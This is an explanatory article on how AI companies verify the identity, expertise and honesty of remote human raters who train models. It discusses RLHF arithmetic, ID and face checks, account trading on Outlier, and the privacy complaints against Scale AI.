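# Verifying the identity and expertise of people who give feedback to AI systems

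## Who gives feedback to AI systems, and what has to be verified

Companies that build AI systems train and test them partly on human judgments. People choose the better of two answers from a model, correct its mistakes or write examples for it to imitate. The industry calls these people annotators, labellers or contributors; *rater* here means any of them. Most work remotely and through intermediaries, so the company using their judgments usually knows them only as accounts. Verifying raters means finding out who is behind each account, what that person knows, and whether that person did the work.

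Much of the demand is now for specialists. Brokers such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 recruit coders, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for customers that include OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The purpose is expert oversight, in which specialists judge AI work that other people cannot judge reliably. A customer who cannot judge the work will also struggle to notice when a specialist is a fake.

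Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, ran a programme for Google called Bulba Experts, whose raters were supposed to be authorities in their fields. Bulba meant Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. In 2025 the business magazine *Inc.* published a report on the programme by Sam Blum, based on internal Scale documents and accounts from former contractors. The documents included complaints about contributors "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes" (Landymore, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*). A former queue manager told *Inc.* that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that the team assigning contributors had dumped 800 spammers into one group, where they spammed every task. Some of the people Scale caught came back through a VPN, which disguises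 where a connection comes from. A former contributor said, "They had no authentication at the beginning" (ArnoldIT, *AI Management*, 2025).

Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had safeguards that removed spam before customers received anything. His account conflicts less than it seems to with what the contractors said about who got in, because a company can admit almost anyone and still filter their work before delivery. Neither side's evidence shows how well Scale's filter worked or how much bad material reached Google's models.

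### From recruitment to trained model

A company that wants its chatbot to give better answers about medication doses usually starts by buying human judgments from a vendor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on that training method, describes the purchase from the customer's side. The customer and vendor agree on long written instructions, and the data then arrive in weekly batches. For a small contract, worth about $500,000, delivery takes about six weeks. Customers can expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Lambert adds that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

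The vendor has to find the pharmacists. Recruitment can look demanding from outside. In The Tynan Files, a technology journalist who applied for a writing job at Outlier, a Scale platform, lists the requirements as a degree from a highly ranked university, a résumé, a cover letter, a LinkedIn profile, a grade average, consent to a background check, a short video interview and an exam, for a job that paid slightly better than fast food. But a requirement in an advertisement is a check only if somebody confirms that applicants meet it, and the former queue manager said this step was missing at Bulba.

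A rater who qualifies then sees a question and two answers from the model, and picks the better one. Companies ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but training generally uses only which answer won. The chosen answer may still be wrong, because the rater only judges it better than the other one. To produce the final records, called preference data, a reviewer may check a sample of the choices, and the company combines the choices when several raters judged the same pair, for instance by majority.

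From these records the company trains a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which answer raters would prefer. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives in its plainest form. For a question *x* and two answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

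where *r* is the score that the reward model assigns to an answer. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent, and a gap of two points gives 88 percent.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) expresses this as minimising the negative logarithm of σ(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)), where *y*⁺ is the answer the rater chose and *y*⁻ is the one the rater rejected. The formula has no term for who cast the vote. Suppose the reward model already scores the correct dose two points above the wrong one. A pharmacist's vote for the correct dose then adds 0.13 to the total that training tries to reduce, while an impostor's vote for the wrong dose adds 2.13. To reduce the impostor's 2.13, training narrows the gap between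 the two scores.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data, unlike the answers in a mathematics dataset, are not ground truth, and that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A rater who cannot check a dose has little else to go on. In the last step, the chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, all without a pharmacist having to read them.

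Specialists increasingly write rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain, rather than just picking the best answer. A language model then applies the rubric. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning built at Scale AI, used this method with 182 professionals who had passed résumé checks and qualification tests. The lawyers held a law degree, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a CFA charter or at least six years' experience. For each question, an expert wrote between 10 and 30 criteria, each either true or false of a given answer and weighted from −10 to 10. Negative weights penalise faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. A second expert reviewed and edited the work. The set contains 19,356 criteria, and when independent experts marked criteria as valid or invalid, agreement was 93.9 percent.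 This figure is reassuring only to the extent that the reviewers' résumés were accurate.

Applying a finished rubric takes less expertise than writing one. On 101 tasks, Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two experts grading the same answers reached 0.589, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 0.605 against the experts. (Real experts, in other words, disagree with each other a good deal, which makes disagreement weak evidence that somebody is a fake.)

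Developers also use rubrics as the reward in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls for criteria that reflect expert guidance, give factual correctness more weight than style, and can each be applied on their own by a grader without specialist knowledge. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 prompts, an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria per prompt, and a Google model as grader. The average score on validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and grading cost about $12. The experimenters chose their best checkpoint using those same validation prompts, which inflates the gain. Style and format improved most, while some factual criteria were still not met.

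*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) goes furthest in reducing the need for specialists. In its method, developers collect a fixed amount of expert grading once, distil it into weighted criteria, and test whether the criteria reproduce the experts' own ranking before using them as a reward. The pilot used general criteria and reserved specialist ones for expert domains. A company that works this way has fewer people to verify, and a second expert can read a named criterion and dispute it. But each of those people matters more, because a false criterion affects every answer the rubric scores, whereas a false comparison is one record among thousands.

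### Six questions about a rater

"Is this rater genuine?" runs together at least six questions, and different people fail each of them.

| Question | Who fails it |
|---|---|
| Is there one real person behind the account? | Someone running many accounts that pass as separate people (a Sybil attack) |
| Is it the person the account names? | An impostor using another person's identity |
| Is that person doing the work? | An account seller, who passes the checks and hands over the login |
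| Is the person competent in this field? | An impostor with a real name and a false or irrelevant qualification |
| Did the person work without forbidden help? | A colluder, who coordinates answers with other raters; a rater who pastes in a chatbot's text |
| Is the person acting in good faith? | A careless rater, who clicks through for the money; a saboteur, who gives wrong answers on purpose |

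Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A passport and a matching face establish a person's name on the day they register, but someone else can be using the account a week later. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a seller on WhatsApp advertising "verified Outlier accounts". The buyer of such an account might still have real expertise, for example as a pharmacist. A real cardiologist working under their own name can paste in a chatbot's opinion, or stop reading the answers at the end of a long evening. Expertise doesn't rule out sabotage either, because it helps a saboteur get wrong answers past a reviewer.

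The distinctions also help in judging a remedy. According to Landymore, Scale's supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot text, which addresses only forbidden help. Memos also called for refusing or removing contributors from particular countries, among them Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. That addresses none of the six, since it turns away a qualified Kenyan doctor (a false reject) and does nothing about an unqualified applicant in a permitted country (a false accept). Scale evidently made false rejects elsewhere too. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes company documents, open to anyone with the link, that labelled some contractors as cheating and listed others as mistakenly banned.

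### Competence at what?

How much expertise a rater needs depends on what the rater is meant to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers seldom tell apart: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The right verdict is the one the designers would have given, and they may overrule a rater whenever they disagree. OpenAI largely took this approach with InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained on human feedback. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out candidates who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Raters don't need a medical degree for a task like choosing between an excited and a neutral tone.

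Raters who supply evidence tell the designers something the designers do not know. The evidence can concern a factual matter, such as Coyne's example of whether a dose is correct. The rater then needs expertise in the field, because designers who disagree with a competent pharmacist have a reason to change their minds. Evidence can also concern what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. For that, a company needs a representative sample of the community or people who understand it well, and these raters need no formal qualification.

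In the third role, raters speak for the public with some authority of their own. Coyne would assign them questions such as whether a chatbot should take a stand in a political controversy. Their verdict counts because of who they are, so the company should select them at random and make the group representative. Requiring a degree, or dropping members who disagree with the majority or the designers, would make the panel unrepresentative. Competence hardly needs checking, but it becomes central to verify that each account belongs to a different real person, since somebody with twenty accounts has twenty votes.

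One answer often mixes all three. A reply about a dose contains a number, which is right or wrong, and has a tone, which is for the company to decide. It may also reflect a decision about whether a chatbot should give such advice at all. Asking raters which answer is better yields a single verdict on all of these. Coyne argues that InstructGPT's instruction to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" left raters unsure whose standard to apply, and recommends splitting the judgment into parts and choosing different raters for each. This takes more computation, as Coyne concedes, and somebody still has to decide how much each part counts, but it would confine the expensive verification to the parts that need it. Coyne assigns dosage to the evidence model partly because designers have no advantage over raters on such a question, a reason that no longer holds if the rater is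 an impostor.

### The arithmetic of screening

Even a good test of expertise can admit more impostors than specialists if most applicants are impostors. Suppose 1,000 people apply to rate medical answers and 50 of them are real specialists. A test that passes 95 percent of the specialists and 10 percent of everyone else would admit about 48 specialists and 95 impostors, so only about a third of the people accepted would be genuine.

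The test still improves the odds that an applicant is genuine, which were 1 to 19 beforehand. A specialist is 9.5 times as likely to pass as an impostor (95 percent divided by 10 percent), so the odds among those who pass are 9.5 to 19, or 1 to 2. Halving the false accepts would raise the genuine share from 33 to 50 percent, while passing every specialist would raise it only to 34 percent. Recruiting from a better pool would help more than either. If half the applicants were specialists, the original test would yield a group about 90 percent genuine. Letting people try again lowers the genuine share, which is why the Bulba contributors who came back after removal matter. If each rejected impostor gets one more attempt with the same 10 percent chance of passing, about 180 impostors get in altogether, and the genuine share falls to roughly a fifth.

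A second check changes the results if it is independent of the first, meaning that an impostor who passed the first is no more likely than any other impostor to pass the second. The table gives average numbers, and every row except the last assumes that each check has the same error rates as the original test.

| Screening | Specialists accepted | Impostors accepted | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
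| One check | 47.5 | 95 | 33% |
| Two independent checks | 45.1 | 9.5 | 83% |
| Three independent checks | 42.9 | 1.0 | 98% |
| Two checks resting on the same CV | 45.1 | 85.5 | 35% |

Each further check also costs the project some real specialists, about seven of the original fifty after three rounds.

The last row supposes that a recruiter screens CVs and then interviews the applicants about what their CVs contain. Someone who invented a career has usually rehearsed it, so the row also assumes that nine in ten of the impostors who pass the first stage pass the second. The interview then raises the genuine share by little more than one percentage point, from 33.3 to 34.5 percent. Asking a licensing body whether the licence exists, and then watching the applicant work through unfamiliar dosage problems, would come much closer to the second row, because a forged licence doesn't help an applicant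 solve the problems. Full independence is still rare. An applicant who is prepared to forge a licence is probably also more willing than most to find someone else to sit the test, so 83 percent is an upper limit for two such checks.

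## Checking who a rater is

An identity check ties an account to a particular person, usually with a document and a photograph of a face. The fullest public description of how to run one is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. It divides the check into three steps. During resolution, the company collects a document and enough details, such as a name, date of birth and government number, to single out one person. During validation, it checks whether the document is genuine and the details are accurate. During verification, it confirms that the document belongs to the applicant. NIST wrote the guidelines for government services, and rating platforms don't have to follow them, but they are useful for comparison because they specify how much error is tolerable at each step.

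Rating platforms run a quicker identity check. According to AlgorithmWatch, a new worker at a company like Outlier gives a name, address and phone number, confirms the number through a link, submits ID and tax information, and connects a payment account, usually PayPal. The companies automate the process to grow their workforce fast.

### Documents and faces

Software or a trained inspector first checks the document's layout and security features, looks for signs of tampering, and checks whether the machine-readable strip agrees with the printed text. NIST also requires the applicant to photograph the document live, which makes it harder to pass off an edited picture. The company then compares the details with the records of the issuer, such as a state's motor vehicle department, or with a source that draws on those records. If everything agrees, the company knows that an authority issued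 such a document to somebody with those details, but not yet that the applicant is that person. The comparison also depends on access to the issuer's records, which may be hard to get for a platform that recruits all over the world.

Judging documents by their appearance is hard. Between July 2025 and January 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested remote identity checks using more than 2,000 documents from 24 US states, according to Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026). Seven document checkers took part. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard and four rejected too many genuine documents. One checker rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of fakes. Another accepted over 10 percent of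 fakes but fewer than 3 percent of genuine documents. The strongest performer, Microblink's own product, accepted 0.88 percent of fakes and rejected 3.15 percent of genuine documents, according to the company's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*.

Passing Microblink's checker multiplies the odds that a document is genuine by about 110 (96.85 percent divided by 0.88 percent). For the checker that accepted 13.8 percent of fakes, the factor is about 7. For a checker that only just met NIST's limit of 10 percent for each kind of error, it would be 9. Two platforms may therefore both advertise document checks even though a pass on one raises the odds more than ten times as much as a pass on the other. DHS also used only American documents, while a platform's raters hold documents from many countries.

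The next step compares the photograph on the document with a selfie. Software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score *s*. The company chooses a threshold *t* and accepts any pair that reaches it. Two errors are possible:

$$\text{FMR}(t) = P(s \ge t \mid \text{different people}), \qquad \text{FNMR}(t) = P(s < t \mid \text{same person})$$

The false match rate (FMR) measures false accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) measures false rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Suppose that scores for different people follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that scores for two pictures of the same person follow the same curve centred on 6. A threshold of 3.72 would then accept one impostor in 10,000 and reject 1.1 percent of genuine users, which is roughly what NIST allows (1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100).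 A company could cut false accepts to one in 100,000 without improving its software by raising the threshold to 4.26, but it would then reject 4.1 percent of genuine users.

For this reason, NIST's tests fix the false match rate and then measure how often each algorithm fails to recognise the right person. The table gives results as of 19 October 2026 from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by Neurotechnology, which took part in the tests.

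| Images compared | False match rate | False non-match rate, best | False non-match rate, median developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and unsupervised kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

Picture quality makes a large difference. Nobody supervises a rater's selfie either, but a phone held at face height probably takes a better picture than a kiosk that crops heads and photographs people from above. DHS tested selfies with 1,632 volunteers and three models of smartphone. The most accurate of the 16 systems, by Paravision, made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric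 Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three systems failed to recognise the right person more than half the time.

Most of these figures come from tests with randomly chosen impostors. When DHS paired people with demographically similar strangers, the median system made 11 times as many false matches, and only seven of the 16 systems kept their false match rate acceptable. An elevenfold increase would take a system at NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Someone using a cousin's passport is more like a demographically similar stranger than a random one.

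Face matching is by far the most accurate part of the check, but its value depends on the document being genuine. Even a perfect matcher would pass an impostor who had put their own photograph on a forged licence, because the two faces match.

### Live people and generated ones

Someone may also try to pass a selfie check by showing the camera a photograph, mask or replayed video, which liveness detection is meant to catch. Active systems require the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones only analyse the image. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on DHS tests of 18 systems. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the department's minimum standard for not rejecting real users, but only one of the 12 met its minimum standard for stopping attacks. Vendors had apparently tuned their products to avoid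 annoying customers.

That passive system, also from Paravision, rejected under 0.5 percent of real users and accepted 1.7 percent of attacks, in 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia rejected 4.8 percent of real users and accepted 3.3 percent of attacks, in 23 seconds. Another active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6 percent of real users. NIST requires that fewer than 7 percent of attacks succeed, so all three would meet its limit.

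An honest applicant has to pass every step. With Microblink's document checker, a face matcher with the highest error rate NIST allows, and Idemia's liveness test, about 9 percent of honest applicants would fail at least one step if the failures are independent. NIST requires companies to offer redress to people who fail a fraud check and describes trained referees who can handle exceptions. A platform that just closes the application loses honest specialists for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

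Passing a liveness test shows that a live person was in front of the camera, if the images came from that camera. In an injection attack, forged video enters the system between the camera and the software that analyses it, so a test's error rates for masks and photographs are a poor guide to how well it detects this kind of attack. NIST requires companies to check for signs that the video did not come from a genuine camera, but acknowledges that the available defences do not cover every case.

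Generative AI has made forged ID images cheap. In April 2025 an engineer demonstrated a passport made with ChatGPT, and imitators soon posted fake Indian identity cards. OpenAI's system then began refusing such requests, according to Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT generated passports and ID cards*. But in June 2026 the detection company AI or Not tested 16 image models from 14 vendors and obtained passports, licences and identity cards that looked authentic to human reviewers in 92 percent of 75 attempts, as Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation* reports. Looking authentic to a person is a lower bar than passing a document check, but some forgeries do pass. The operator of OnlyFake, a website that sold more than 10,000 images of fake IDs at $15 each, pleaded guilty in a US federal court, and Signzy's *How AI-Generated Fake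 IDs Bypass KYC Document Verification* cites reports that customers used the images to get through checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

Detectors for such material perform much worse than face matchers. In a 2025 study called FantasyID, several leading forgery detectors missed nearly half of the manipulated documents, even when set to raise false alarms on 10 percent of genuine ones, according to Bureau's *Detecting AI-Generated Fake IDs Before They Pass Verification*. Detectors may also perform worse in real use than in the laboratory. Scam AI, which sells detection software, collected 847 face swaps from eight tools in real use. Detectors scored over 30 points lower on these than on academic test images, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. Vendors of detection software have an interest in alarming figures. Human inspection is a weak alternative to detectors, since ASIS International,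 an association of security professionals, concludes that human reviewers can no longer reliably spot deepfakes.

A better defence is to rely less on a document's appearance and check the issuer's digital signature. NIST's strongest class of document carries digitally signed data, as does the chip in a modern passport, which also stores the holder's photograph. An image model can draw a convincing passport, but it cannot produce the issuing state's signature. If a company reads the chip, an impostor needs a genuine document, and the easiest way to get one is to find an owner willing to cooperate.

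### Phone, location and payment

The remaining checks at sign-up concern contact details, location and payment. Entering a code sent by text message shows that someone controlled the phone number at that moment, but the company must assume that this person is the applicant. NIST requires the code to have at least six digits and expire within ten minutes. It also suggests supporting checks, such as whether the number recently moved to a new user or device and how long the subscription has existed. It forbids companies to verify identity with questions that only the right person should be able to answer, presumably because so many answers have leaked.

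A company infers location mainly from the network address of a connection, the country of the phone number and the address on the document. Services that relay traffic can change the network address, so that the connection appears to come from somewhere else. NIST requires companies to look out for known relays, but a blocklist misses relays that appeared after its last update.

A rater's location matters for tax, export rules and what the company has promised its customer. *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026) describes how Outlier began to demand government ID and proof of location, and froze thousands of Nigerian accounts. Ukoh blames TikTok creators who attracted many newcomers by advertising ways around the platform's restrictions. The freeze removed the newcomers along with people who had been working there quietly for months. All of them had broken the location rule,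 but the check could not show which of them did good work.

Tax and payment details show who is liable for the earnings and who receives them. One method NIST accepts is to make a tiny deposit into a bank account and have the applicant report the exact amount, which is good evidence that the applicant controls the account. But the person who receives the money may not have done the work, since they could pass part of the payment to someone else who did.

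### Who works on the account

All these checks take place before the first task, and an account can change hands afterwards. Someone who rents out their account can pass every check honestly because the document, face, phone and bank account are their own. NIST requires a company to notify the person at a validated address once the check succeeds, which lets a victim of identity theft object, but the owner of a rented account has no reason to do so.

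AlgorithmWatch sent two reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, into this market under false names. On Facebook and WhatsApp they found people trading accounts at Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. One of their aliases was Bartolome, a Spanish resident. In a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, a man with a Kenyan number asked Bartolome for his details so that he could open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. The man said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work. The reporters went along with him but stopped when Outlier's system asked for photo ID. If they had continued, the Spanish document and phone number would both have been genuine.

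Bartolome had less success buying an account. A seller asked $70 for one that supposedly paid $35 an hour, then demanded another $30, which Bartolome paid, and then $50 more. Bartolome refused the last demand and never received anything. Another trader offered access to an Indian account for $25, though few people want those because the pay is low.

The second alias, a Romanian called Tudor, advertised for "taskers" to work on an Outlier account in return for 40 percent of its earnings. Six people from Kenya replied. One claimed skills in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and said the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50 percent. Another, who called himself a project lead, managed a team of taskers. He complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he couldn't work out how it had detected them.

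If that is true, Outlier's detection works at least some of the time, but a single broker had got at least 40 accounts past the sign-up check. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier also told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people. When the reporters asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks, the company did not answer directly. Its statement said, "Every contributor must pass identity verification before accessing work", and mentioned behavioural signals, fraud detection and the deactivation of suspicious accounts. The quoted sentence is about new accounts, and the company gave no figures for what its signals catch later.

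The size of the trade is harder to establish. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, about 40 of which have since been removed for breaking the site's policies. Internal records at Scale AI show that the company has fought such fraud. But the number of groups measures advertising, not sales, and Bartolome's loss of $100 suggests that some advertisers have no accounts to sell. The evidence shows that people rent and sell accounts and that companies know it, but not what share of ratings comes from someone other than the account's owner.

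Someone who shares or borrows an account, like the pharmacist who buys one, may still give sound answers. Experts told AlgorithmWatch that families in the gig economy sometimes share one account, each member working when free, and that some couriers lend theirs without charge to friends who have no right to work. In South America, people have handed over valuable accounts to settle debts. Some data labellers keep several accounts in case one is suspended, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, and a specialist whom a platform has wrongly banned might see few alternatives to using another account. Sharing or transferring an account is still a problem for the company, because its record of qualifications and past accuracy is tied to the account, and it can no longer tell whom that record describes.

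Pay makes the temptation much stronger. Platforms set rates by what is customary in each country, and AFP reports that data labellers in Europe and America earn much more than the majority, who live in low-wage countries. Let *W* be the hourly rate on an account in a rich country, *w* the rate on an account at home, and *k* the tasker's share. The tasker gains whenever

$$kW > w$$

A tasker who keeps 40 percent of the pay from someone else's account earns more than the local rate if the foreign rate is over two and a half times as high. With a 50 percent share, the foreign rate must be more than double. If an account really paid $35 an hour, the tasker would get $14 and the owner would get $21 for doing nothing. If the platform refuses applicants from the tasker's country, any share is an improvement. That may explain why all six people who answered Tudor's advertisement came from Kenya,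 where Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, employed many people until it closed its operations in March 2024. Country bans and country-based pay are therefore partly responsible for the trade in accounts that identity checks have to catch. Paying one rate for the same work everywhere would remove much of the profit from this trade, but it would also remove the savings that presumably led companies to pay by country.

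### Checking again during the work

The policy of Handshake AI, which manages annotation and evaluation projects, requires that only the verified account holder log in, do the work and submit tasks. It forbids false documents, impersonation and altered images or videos. The company may ask for proof of identity, qualifications and location before a project starts and periodically afterward. Penalties range from restrictions on access or payment to permanent deactivation. However, the policy sets no schedule for repeat checks, and a rule against lending an account deters people only if they expect to be caught.

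The most direct way to enforce a rule against sharing accounts is to ask for another selfie during work and compare it with the one from sign-up. Suppose someone else does 80 percent of the sessions on an account while the owner is out of reach. Five checks at random moments would miss this only about once in 3,000 times. If a friend does just one session in ten, five checks would miss it 59 percent of the time, and the company would need 29 checks for a 95 percent chance of noticing. Repeated face checks therefore work best against a broker on another continent and work badly within a household, where the owner can come to the camera when asked.

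Frequent checks also make it more likely that an honest rater will fail one. At NIST's limit of 1 percent for false rejects, an honest rater who is checked every week for 50 weeks has a 40 percent chance of failing at least once. With daily checks, 250 a year, the chance rises to 92 percent. Allowing a second attempt at each weekly check would cut the 40 percent to about 0.5 percent if the two attempts were independent, but they seldom are, since the rater usually has the same camera and the same poor lighting. One failed selfie is a reason to look more closely, but a platform that automatically bans people for it will mostly ban honest raters unless account sharing is common.

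Device recognition takes less effort from the rater. The platform combines characteristics of the rater's hardware and software into an identifier, which NIST calls a fingerprint, and compares it at each login. The same identifiers can link several accounts to one operator. A sudden change can be a sign that someone else is using the account, particularly if the location changes too. But because the method recognises a device rather than a person, it can miss a switch between siblings who share a laptop and flag an honest rater who buys a new one. It is sensible to ask for a face check when the device is unfamiliar, so that other raters don't have to take a selfie every week.

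Typing patterns cover the hours between logins, which the other two methods leave out. Software learns the rhythm of a person's keystrokes and checks for changes. This suits raters who write long answers or rubrics, but someone who only clicks on the better of two answers provides little data beyond mouse movements. The software also needs to learn from the right person. If a buyer has worked on the account since its first day, the software has learned the buyer's typing and will detect a change only if the owner comes back. A change in rhythm shows at best that someone else is typing, and an injured hand or a new keyboard can also cause one.

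NIST classes keystroke patterns, typing speed and mouse movements as biometrics, together with faces and fingerprints, so its guidelines call for explicit consent and a way to have the data deleted. Consent can offer little protection when a job depends on it. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) tells the story of Katya, a pseudonymous writer who had lost her work to automation. Mercor offered her a contract on condition that she accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer, and she signed at once. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that five privacy complaints in Europe now challenge Outlier's tracking and biometric checks, which Scale AI defends as disclosed and agreed to.

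## What identity checks cost raters, and how to prove less

The Vienna privacy organisation noyb filed the five European complaints against Scale AI on 27 October 2026 on behalf of individual Outlier raters. Two went to the Austrian data protection authority and one each to the authorities of France, Italy and the Netherlands. A company with its main European office in one EU country deals mostly with that country's regulator, but Scale AI has no such office, as Rijo explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026). The four regulators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same selfie.

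### The complaints against Outlier

According to the complaints, raters must send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company, and Scale repeats these checks without explaining why. Tracking software also records their keystrokes and mouse movements while they work. Four raters who asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 got no answer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. EU law normally gives a company one month to reply.

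Much of the technical evidence comes from DiPLab, a research group that studies platform labour, and Reversing.Works, a collective that analyses software in support of gig workers. Their 15 October report draws on 35 interviews and an analysis of Outlier's software. According to Carrer's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), it identifies 16 tools that monitor raters and send data to outside companies, from social networks to AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The complaints that Reuters saw mention up to 19 trackers. DiPLab also found that someone could turn the recorded data into a video replaying an entire work session.

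EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that, for the Dutch complaint, a rater's network traffic on 22 May 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory, among others. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input. Le Bonniec and Casilli's *AI Workers' rights litigation* describes interviews, technical analysis and lawsuits as three steps of one project, so the researchers were looking for violations from the start. This calls for caution about the interviews, since the researchers chose whom to talk to. It matters less for the network traffic, because a regulator can repeat the measurement.

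Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on 28 October. It said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. Those purposes could justify Persona's checks and perhaps some recording of work, but they poorly explain connections to advertising networks. According to Popular AI, Outlier's privacy policy describes sharing personal information with such networks for marketing. At least some of the tracking is probably unrelated to verification, so Scale could stop that part without helping impostors. No regulator had ruled on the complaints by early November.

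### Biometric data and consent

The dispute concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU. A company needs a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or its own "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the rights of the people concerned.

Biometric data get stronger protection. A photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when software converts it into measurements that can confirm who somebody is, as face matching does. Article 9 forbids using such data to identify people unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests, and most of the others depend on specific legislation or on circumstances that have little to do with a rating platform.

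This makes Scale's position harder to defend for faces than for screens. In its notice on screen monitoring, Scale says that it relies on legitimate interests rather than consent, Popular AI reports. Raters who refuse lose access to paid sessions on the monitored projects but can work on others. Scale can't make the same argument for face matching, which probably stands or falls on whether raters consented freely. (Recording what someone types is a different matter again. It becomes biometric only if software uses the rhythm of the typing to identify the person.)

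Under the GDPR, consent is doubtful when a contract depends on it but the data isn't needed to perform the contract. European regulators are particularly sceptical of consent at work, because people can rarely refuse an employer without fearing the consequences. Outlier classifies its raters as independent contractors, but a contractor who needs the money is hardly freer to refuse. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, Scale forces raters through "an invasive biometric verification to earn money".

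Platforms can argue that they have to know whom they are paying, which is a good reason to check identity but a weaker reason to use face-matching software. An employee could instead compare a rater's face with their passport on a video call. Offering that option would cost more, but it would make the consent of raters who still chose the automatic check much more credible.

The law may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would add an exception for confirming someone's identity when the biometric data, or the means of checking them, stay under that person's sole control. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* objects that most of the amendments lower protection by making it "flexible and optional in practice". But this exception would at least favour platforms that match a face on the rater's own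 phone over those that collect copies.

### The Mercor breach

Copies can be stolen. In late March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from companies that installed the library, including Mercor, the broker of specialist raters.

Some accounts of what the hackers took are better confirmed than others. Mercor told *Fortune* that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside investigators were at work (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of raters talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not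 answer specific questions about the gang's claims.

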